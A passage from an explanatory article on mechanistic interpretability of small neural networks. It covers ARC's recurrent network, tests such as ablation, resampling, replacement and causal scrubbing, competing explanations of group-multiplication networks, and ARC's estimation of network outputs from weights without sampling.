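The hand-built 22-neuron network does not explain the trained one. It has six more hidden neurons, and ARC has not matched most of the trained neurons to neurons in it. The accuracy figures also imply that the hand-built network is right and the trained one wrong on at least 3.7% of sequences, whereas a faithful reconstruction would reproduce those mistakes.

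ARC gives two further reasons for stopping its analysis there. Most of the other 11 neurons have many substantial incoming weights, so their formulas do not simplify in the same way. The formulas for the first five are also approximate, and their errors matter more as the analysis moves on to more complex neurons.

### What readers found in the same network

One reader of ARC's post fitted a formula to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. For each, the reader took the total it receives from the other hidden units and itself, before the next number is added, and approximated it as

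a × M + b × max(S, 0)

where M is the running maximum and S is the second-largest number so far. The coefficients a and b differ between neurons and depend on how many steps ago the largest number appeared. The fit had an R² of 0.992, or about 0.95 on some subsets of the data.

For three of the four neurons, ARC's approximate weights predict this formula, with every coefficient equal to 0 or 1. In the table below, S is 0 if the second-largest number is negative.

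| Neuron | Total if the latest number is the largest | Total if the number before the latest is the largest | Total if the largest came earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| n7 | M | M | M |
| n6 | S | M | M |
| n1 | M | S | M |

The regression on activations and the derivation from weights agree, which is good evidence for both. The regression also covers neuron 8, which is not among the five neurons ARC explains.

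The high R² is less impressive than it looks, because M alone would do well. If neuron 6 had exactly the weights in ARC's approximation, M would explain about 87% of the variance in its total after ten random numbers. The exceptions are the few cases when the latest number is the largest, which are also the cases in which neuron 6 supplies new information. A score of 0.95 on a subset may therefore leave much of the neuron's distinctive behaviour unexplained.

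The reader acknowledged that they could only partly explain how the weights produce the fitted coefficients and that they had not examined ten of the other neurons. They also did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position, which it has to output.

Keane studied that question with his simplified inputs, in which only the two largest numbers are nonzero. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, so he found no small set of neurons that performs the task by itself. He divided the neurons into comparators, "wave" neurons, "bridge" neurons and three special cases (neurons 2, 4 and 9). He also found that neuron 7 makes a fairly pure comparison with the running maximum, as ARC's formula predicts.

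In Keane's account, the network stores position as an angle. After a large number arrives, the hidden state moves along a spiral, turning a little with each step. The final angle therefore indicates how long ago the number appeared, and the output weights convert this angle into scores for the ten positions.

The angle does not show which of two positions holds the largest number and which holds the second-largest. If the largest number is third and the second-largest is seventh, the final hidden state is very similar to the one produced when the two are swapped. Keane found that the two states differ by an offset about a quarter as large as the main spiral. The offset raises the score of the second-largest number's position and lowers the score of the largest number's position. Its sign flips when the numbers are swapped.

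Keane's description covers the output, which ARC's five formulas do not. But it summarises patterns in activations recorded only on the simplified inputs. Someone replying to his comment asked whether he could turn the description into a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy, which would require him to "deduce correlations from the weights, rather than just observe them empirically".

He then looked at which ReLUs are on at each step. Once that pattern is known, each step is linear, and multiplying the steps together gives a single matrix. Keane calculated this matrix for every pair of positions. The size of a matrix's largest eigenvalue indicates how much repeated use of the matrix would magnify a signal. It ranges from 0.76 to 1.05 when the largest number comes first, and from 1.37 to 2.91 when the second-largest comes first.

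These matrices come from the weights, so the analysis is closer to meeting the request in the reply. However, Keane still has to know which ReLUs are on, and he used the patterns for sequences with only two non-zero numbers. Ordinary sequences contain eight more numbers that can switch units on or off. Keane was unsure whether he had met the request.

ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have since organised a contest to predict the average activations of neurons from a network's weights. The contest starts with random networks. AIcrowd describes finding such methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". Contestants may use sampling, but ARC expects the best algorithms to avoid it.

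A successful method may not produce an algorithm that people can read. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a full explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. Another algorithm would use the explanation to estimate the network's behaviour.

### Reading the weights alone

For some networks, a researcher can recover the algorithm without recording any activations. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) does this for several small networks that compute logical formulas.

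The network in their introductory example has 16 yes/no inputs, 16 hidden ReLUs and one output. They divided the inputs into eight random pairs and trained the network to output yes if both inputs in any pair were 1. Inputs 3 and 11 formed one pair.

The raw table of weights, with a row for each hidden unit and a column for each input, looked disordered. Adler and colleagues then put paired inputs next to each other and kept only the units with positive output weights. In those rows, the two columns of each pair were almost identical. For example, inputs 3 and 11 both had positive weights into units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. If we ignore the other inputs, each of these units computes roughly

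ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − b)

after rescaling, where b is large enough that one input alone has little or no effect. The six units together detect the pair.

Labelling units separately would not have worked well. Unit 4 responds to four different pairs, and also when inputs 3 and 4 are both 1, although those inputs belong to different pairs. The network still distinguishes this case from a true pair because inputs 3 and 4 share only two units with positive output weights, and unit 3, whose output weight is negative, offsets their effect. With 16 units and eight pairs, each pair could have had its own unit. Adler and colleagues suggest that training produced overlapping groups because there are many more ways to arrange them. Michaud and colleagues made a similar argument about stored numbers.

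Adler and colleagues then recovered the pairs without knowing them in advance. They replaced every first-layer weight with its absolute value and calculated the correlation between every two columns. They then matched each input with the one whose column correlated most strongly with its own. Taking absolute values helps because paired inputs tend to have weights of opposite sign in units with negative output weights. A random guess would find the right partner one time in 15. In tests on ten random formulas for each network size and amount of training data, the method recovered nearly every pair whenever the network had enough data to learn the task well.

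The same reasoning shows, without running any inputs, that the four-bit parity network's output depends only on k. All four columns of its first-layer weights are identical, so swapping two input bits can't change any hidden unit's activation.

These successes depend on knowing what to look for. Adler and colleagues' matching method assumes that the formula consists of pairs, and most of their evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer. They describe their work on deeper networks as preliminary. ARC's recurrent network is even harder to explain because all ten numbers enter through the same 16 weights, so the positions don't have separate columns that can be compared. A number's position affects the result only through the steps that follow it.

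## Testing the proposed algorithm

A proposed algorithm should predict both the network's answers and what happens when someone changes a hidden unit while the network is running. An investigator can test the second prediction in several ways, some much stricter than others, and the four-bit parity network is small enough to do each test by hand.

### Ablation

An *ablation* replaces a unit's activation with a constant. If h2 is always 0, the four-bit network's output is h1 + h3 − h4. If outputs above 0.5 count as 1 and all others as 0, the thermometer theory predicts seven errors from this ablation, on the six strings with two 1s and the one string with four.

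| k | Strings | Correct answer | Output with h2 = 0 | Output with h2 = 11/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 (wrong) |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0.31 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0.31 |

The network makes exactly these seven errors. That is better evidence than a drop in accuracy alone, because few other theories predict errors on the same strings. If h2 copied the first bit, for example, it would already be 0 on 0110, 0101 and 0011, so fixing it at 0 could not cause the errors on those strings.

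The last column shows that the choice of constant matters. Fixing h2 at its average activation, 11/16, causes four errors instead of seven, with no strings in common. An investigator therefore has to work out what the theory predicts for the constant being used.

The number of errors is also a poor measure of a unit's importance. Fixing h1, h2, h3 or h4 at 0 causes 8, 7, 4 or 1 errors respectively, although all four units play the same kind of role. h4 matters only for the input 1111.

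The decoy g fails this test. Its correlation with the count is 0.58, higher than h1's 0.52, so an investigator might include it in the proposed counter. But if the network contains g and the output gives it a weight of 0, fixing g at any value changes none of the sixteen answers, so g has no part in the algorithm.

A unit can contribute to the output even if ablating it has no effect, because another unit may do the same job. Suppose the network has two identical copies of h2, each with an output weight of −0.7. All sixteen answers are still correct, and they stay correct if either copy is fixed at 0. Fixing both at 0 brings back the seven errors. To detect this kind of redundancy, the investigator has to ablate units in groups as well as one at a time.

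### Swapping activations between inputs

*Resampling* replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another input, and the theory determines which other inputs are allowed. If h2 depends only on the number of 1s (k), its activation on 1100 can replace its activation on 0011, and no such swap should change the output. The full theory, that h2 is on when k is at least 2, also allows swaps between strings with two, three and four 1s, and these don't change the output either.

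A wrong description allows swaps that cause errors. The table below shows the average result over every swap that each description allows, including swaps of a string with itself. The last column rescales this average so that 0% is the result when strings can be swapped with any other string or themselves, and 100% means no errors.

| Claim about h2 | Average errors on 16 strings | Share recovered |
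|---|---|---|
| It depends on whether at least two bits are 1 | 0 | 100% |
| It depends on whether two neighbouring bits are both 1 | 3.4 | 32% |
| It depends on the first bit | 4.4 | 11% |
| Its value doesn't matter | 4.9 | 0% |

The description based on neighbouring bits agrees with h2 on 13 of the 16 strings but recovers only 32%. Under this description, 1010 and 1000 are equivalent because neither has neighbouring 1s, but swapping h2 between them makes the answer wrong for both.

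A high score is not always informative. Under the claim that h2 depends on the entire string, each string can be swapped only with itself, so the claim scores 100% without explaining anything. No other string has the same count as 0000 or 1111, so same-count swaps don't test those two strings. The decoy can also pass if the investigator looks only at the output. Swapping g between 1000 and 0010 doesn't change the output, because the output doesn't depend on g. But the swap changes g from 1 to 0, and if g really counted the 1s, it would have the same value for both strings.

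The result also depends on whether several units are swapped together. The earlier pair of units, a and b, carry the count only through their average. This average stays correct if both units take their activations from the same string with the right count, but it may change if they take them from different strings. For 1000, taking only a from 0100 changes the average from 1 to −1. Testing the true claim that the pair carries the count therefore requires swapping both units together, because separate swaps test the false claim that each unit carries it alone.

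Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Scrubbing*, argue for resampling a unit's activation instead of fixing it at zero or its average. In their view, people who call a component unimportant usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task. Fixing the activation at a constant tests something else, since later layers may never normally receive that value. For example, they never normally receive the average of h2, because h2 is only ever 0 or 1.

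### Replacing units with formulas

Any unit that depends only on k passes the same-count swap test, even if the investigator is wrong about how it depends on k. *Replacement* is stricter because it substitutes the formula's value for the unit's activation on every input. Replacing h2 with [k ≥ 2] leaves all sixteen outputs unchanged. If the investigator had mistakenly used [k ≥ 3], the network would answer wrongly on all six strings with two 1s.

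The investigator can then replace all the hidden units with their formulas at once. For the four-bit network, this produces a program with none of the original hidden units. In a trained network, each formula may be slightly wrong, and the errors can add up even if every unit passes when tested individually.

The result of a replacement test depends on the inputs used. On the five strings that fill with 1s from the left, the second bit can replace h2 without changing any output. Over all sixteen strings, the same replacement causes four errors, on 0100, 1010, 1001 and 0011. An explanation developed on one set of inputs should therefore be tested on another set chosen to make it fail. If there are too many inputs to list, useful choices include extreme counts, longer inputs and cases that break the usual link between two features.

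Retraining the network from new random weights tests the broader claim that training generally produces the proposed algorithm. If the explanation fails on a new network, that refutes the broader claim but not the explanation of the original network, because trained parity networks can differ internally.

### Causal scrubbing and balanced brackets

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed *causal scrubbing* in 2022 to test a whole explanation by resampling activations. The investigator draws a diagram of which parts of the network matter and which feature each part represents. The procedure then works backwards from the output, replacing each activation with one from a random input that has the same value of the claimed feature. Parts that the diagram leaves out get activations from any input. All the replacements happen in the same run, so the result is one score for the complete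 explanation.

Redwood applied the method to a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer. The network had learned to decide whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced, meaning that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket after it. The network was right on 99.99% of random strings.

Earlier work had suggested that the network counts brackets from right to left. Let p be the proportion of brackets from a given position to the end of the string that are opening brackets. A string is balanced if p is exactly 0.5 for the whole string and at most 0.5 at every position. Redwood's researchers thought that two of the heads checked the overall count and a third checked for positions where p was above 0.5.

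They measured the results by *loss*, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. A score of 100% means the scrubbed network has the same loss as the original, and 0% means its loss is as high as if its answers had been shuffled among the strings.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads check that the counts are equal, and a third checks p at every position | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the first bracket is open | 93% |
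| As above, with an account of how the two heads get their information | 88% |
| As above, but with an account only of how the third head gets its information | 84% |
| Both accounts together | 72% |

Scores fell as the explanation became more specific, because a more detailed claim allows more replacements. The tests also exposed mistakes. The first hypothesis treated all strings with equal counts as equivalent, but one of the heads often rejected strings that began with a closing bracket. Adding that condition raised the score from 88% to 93%. Redwood's researchers noted that they could not have known from the first score alone that anything was missing. Equal counts, an opening first bracket and overall balance occur together so often that a slightly wrong feature can score well.

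The researchers also got p wrong. They had assumed that a head in the first layer attended only to brackets from its own position onwards, but it also gave some weight to earlier ones. The account of the third head recovered 77% with the original p and 84% after p was adjusted for the earlier brackets.

The score also rose from 77% to 84% when the researchers split the third head's input into several parts and resampled each part separately, but this improvement was not real. Splitting the input makes the claim more specific, which should not raise the score. It rose because separate resampling diluted signals that a string was unbalanced, which happened to help the answers. The researchers did not accept the gain, and they suggested letting an opponent choose which permitted replacements to make together.

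The percentages are also hard to interpret. The final explanation recovered 72% of the loss, but that doesn't mean the researchers understood 72% of the computation. The scrubbed network's loss was 1.22, while a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance, the true proportion, would have a loss of only 0.57. The 72% looks respectable because the original network is extremely confident, so shuffling its answers produces a loss of 4.30. The explanation could still have some value, since an overconfident network can carry useful information.

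Causal scrubbing can also accept a false explanation. Chan and colleagues say this can happen when a hypothesis is too vague and leaves out a correlation that matters. One of the method's developers later commented that they no longer knew what its scores meant. Buck Shlegeris, who also worked on the method and may have written that comment, said the work produced negative results that led the group to abandon interpretability research a few months later. He recommended judging methods by whether they help with a practical task.

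### Two explanations of the same networks

Researchers can apply several of these tests and still disagree, as they did over another family of small networks. These networks learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and applying one after another always gives one of the 120. Mathematicians call this collection a *group*. Each network receives two rearrangements, passes them through one layer of ReLUs, and scores each of the 120 possible answers. There are only 120² = 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can run every one.

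In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that these networks multiply matrices. Each rearrangement can correspond to a matrix (a square table of numbers), chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. A network could look up the matrices for its two inputs, multiply them with its ReLUs, and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The rotations that networks use for modular addition are a special case of these matrices.

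Much of the evidence was correlational. In one network, the answer scores correlated at 0.767 with the predictions from a set of four-by-four matrices and at 0.509 with those from a simpler set that records only whether a rearrangement is odd or even. The two predictions are uncorrelated with each other, so together they explain 84.8% of the variance, the sum of the squared correlations. Keeping only these two parts of the scores, and so removing the remaining 15% of the variance, reduced the loss by 70%. Chughtai and his co-authors also reported that they could extract the product matrices from the hidden activations, and that ablating the predicted parts destroyed performance.

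*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained 128 networks of the same design and reached a different conclusion. It found that the total a hidden unit received from one input usually took only a few values. These values corresponded to *cosets*, equal-sized sets into which a group divides. For example, the 120 rearrangements form five cosets of 24 according to where they move the first object.

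Two units can check whether the combined rearrangement moves object 1 to place 5. The first rearrangement moves object 1 to some place p, and the second moves whatever is in some place q to place 5, so the combination moves object 1 to place 5 exactly when p = q. Suppose one unit assigns 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible values of p, and the negatives of those numbers to the same values of q. Its total is 0 when p = q, so a positive total shows that object 1 has not gone to place 5. A second unit with the signs reversed detects the cases where the first unit's total is negative. Repeating this check for all 25 combinations of object and place identifies the combined rearrangement.

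To find the cosets, Stander and colleagues used a measure related to the correlation ratio. They added up a unit's variance within each coset and divided the sum by its total variance to get C. With m cosets, η² = 1 − C/m. For one unit and a division into six cosets, C was 2.96 partway through training, which gives an η² of 0.51. After another 30,000 training steps, C was below 0.00001 and η² was almost exactly 1. They tested every unit against all 156 subgroups, each of which gives its own division into cosets. More than 99% of units had a C below 1, which was a loose cut-off, and removing the others left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks.

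They then intervened on the networks:

| Change to the network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% |
| Replace each ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

The coset theory predicted all of these results. Stander and colleagues thought the last was especially strong evidence, because the loss also fell, which the matrix theory gave no reason to expect. They added that most of the earlier evidence fitted both theories. Counting the cosets that two rearrangements share produces scores that correlate with the matrix predictions, even if the network never multiplies a matrix. They looked for the matrix multiplication and found only the odd-or-even part of it.

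Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a weakness in the interventions. They repeated three of the interventions on a network trained to add modulo 53, exchanging the two inputs' weights, reversing signs and replacing the ReLUs. The results went in the same direction as in the original experiments, even though this network could not have been following the coset algorithm, because 53 is prime and the numbers modulo 53 have no useful cosets. Passing the interventions was therefore weak support for the coset theory, although they could have refuted it.

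*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that networks that add modulo a prime rely on approximate cosets, such as numbers about four apart. If so, the network used for comparison may have more in common with the coset theory than its exact mathematics suggests, which would make the comparison less clear-cut than it appeared.

Wu and colleagues concluded that both earlier groups had described individual units correctly but had not explained how the units work together. In their account, the units for the four-by-four matrices use five evenly spaced vectors, and each matrix only rearranges these five. A minimal set has 25 units, one for each ordered pair of vectors. Adding the contributions of all 25 gives each possible answer a score that depends only on how it differs from the correct one, whichever two rearrangements the network received.

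This account also explains the earlier puzzle of why networks learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size. The first set needs at least 25 units, whereas the second needs 100 because its smallest suitable collection has ten vectors.

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues tried to turn each into a proof of a network's accuracy. For each explanation, they built an idealised network that followed it exactly and calculated how far the correct answer's score led the others. They then calculated an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is greater than this limit, the real network must give the right answer. In the idealised network based on their own explanation, the lead is the same for every input, so running it once covers all 14,400.

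Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 newly trained networks. Running every input took 2.20 seconds per network and gave an average accuracy of 100%. The proofs based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. On inspection, many of the networks without a guarantee departed from the explanation, for example by leaving out some pairs of vectors. The proofs based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. The matrix explanation didn't lead to a useful guarantee either, because it did not specify how the ReLUs do the multiplication.

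A guarantee of 0% does not show that the coset explanation is false. The proof had to be based on the worst case wherever the explanation left something unspecified, and its designers acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. All the networks had the properties that the two earlier groups reported. The explanations differed in how much they left out, which neither the correlations nor the interventions had measured.

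### When several explanations pass

Sometimes a test cannot separate two explanations even in principle. Suppose an investigator replaces h2 in the four-bit network with another yes/no function of the input, and accepts the replacement if all sixteen answers remain correct after the cut at 0.5. The replacement must be 0 on the four strings with one 1, and 1 on the seven with two or four 1s. Either value gives the right answer on 0000 and the four strings with three 1s, so 2⁵ = 32 functions pass.

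Replacing h2 with one of these functions, "the number of 1s is even", gives outputs of −1, 1, 0, 2 and 0 for k = 0 to 4, which become the correct answers after the cut. An investigator could conclude that h2 already computes the parity, although it only detects whether there are at least two 1s. Comparing the outputs before the cut, or h2's own activations, rules out the other 31 functions, but comparing only the answers does not.

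Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a 2025 result by Méloux and others that generalizes the problem. One algorithm can match several *circuits*, the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, and one circuit can match several algorithms. This is true whether researchers start with a list of possible algorithms or with the circuit. Finding an explanation that fits therefore doesn't rule out others.

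Sun and Toneva respond by asking only whether two networks share an explanation, whatever it may be. They create variants of each network that should follow its algorithm, then measure the similarity between networks by how easily a linear transformation can turn one's hidden activations into the other's. If the two original networks share an algorithm, each should on average be no more similar to its own variants than to the other network.

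They tested the method on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. On a scale where 1 means the activations cannot distinguish the two sets of networks, pairs with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The method can therefore recognise broad differences between algorithms as well as exact matches.

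The correct grouping is less certain for language models. Sun and Toneva made variants by changing components that earlier studies had found unimportant to the task, so a mistake in those studies would carry over to the grouping. The method also doesn't identify the shared algorithm. For example, it could confirm that two parity networks work alike without showing whether they count ones or zeros.

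Having several explanations is not a problem when they are translations of each other, like the thermometer code and its version with one unit per count. But the 32 functions give different activations for h2 on particular strings. Someone who plans to alter the network needs to know which function is right.

### Estimating behaviour without sampling

ARC's stricter standard is that an explanation should make it possible to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC applied this standard to the small trained networks of *AlgZoo*.

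The test needs the limit on computation because, with unlimited time, anyone can find a small network's accuracy by running every input, without understanding the network. For a similar reason, Wu and colleagues required their proofs to be faster than a full check. An explanation that identifies real structure should save computation, because it shows which cases behave alike.

Deleting h16 from the 16-bit parity network makes it wrong only on the string of all ones, an error rate of 1 in 65,536. We can work this out from the formula for the output, whereas a random sample of 10,000 strings would usually contain no errors and suggest a rate of zero. Likewise, someone who knows that Jane Street's network compares hashes can calculate how rarely a random text matches, even though the rate is too low to estimate from any feasible sample.

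Rare events are a large part of ARC's motivation. If a dangerous output is rare enough, ordinary training may never produce an example of it, in which case the network will not learn to avoid it. A good estimate calculated from the weights could still account for the danger, and training could then reduce it. ARC's researchers also conjecture that some mechanistic method can match any other way of estimating a network's behaviour, provided the method has access to how the network was trained. Their intuition is that deliberately choosing what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. They call the conjecture bold because it implies that you could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

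In May 2026, ARC reported that it had outperformed sampling for one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary layered networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The task was to estimate each output's average over these inputs for a given set of weights.

For a single ReLU, this is simple. If its total input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average activation is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. An estimate from 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.06. In a deeper network, the totals are no longer exactly normal and different units are correlated. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues therefore keep a summary of the whole layer's activations and update it as follows:

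1. They start with the known distribution of the inputs.
2. At each set of weights, they calculate the means and covariances of the new totals, along with higher-order terms that describe departures from a normal distribution. (The general name for all these quantities is *cumulants*.)
3. At each ReLU, they use a series approximation to update the summary.
4. At the end, they read off the estimated average of each output.

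Tracking more of the higher-order terms takes more computation but generally makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough. The paper proves that, when the number of layers is fixed, the network is wide enough and the target error is small enough, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs.

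In networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each, the best versions of the algorithm had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the advantage was between 10 and 100 times. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current programs are less efficient in running time.

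The method also estimated the probabilities of rare events well. In one test, the available computation would have been enough for 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, that many samples would usually include no occurrences, but the new method's typical error was under 30% of the true probability.

But random networks are a special case, because training has not given them an algorithm to find. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, their method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the method has good guarantees only for random weights. A trained network might require treating the structure that training created separately from the randomness that remains. They also don't know whether a mechanistic method can match sampling in narrow or very deep networks.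 The 432-parameter network is trained, has only 16 hidden units and applies its ReLUs ten times in succession, so the result for random networks does not explain it.

An explanation can also be useful without meeting ARC's standard. In the same comment, the developer who no longer knew what the causal scrubbing scores meant proposed judging explanations by whether they help someone find inputs that fool a network or tell apart the mechanisms it uses. An incomplete explanation may be enough for either. Knowing that a head in the bracket checker rejects strings that start with a closing bracket suggests which strings to try when looking for ones that fool the network, even if the full explanation leaves much of the loss unexplained. Gurnee and colleagues likewise changed where Claude 3.5 Haiku started a new line by altering six components, without first calculating how often the model gets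 its line breaks right.
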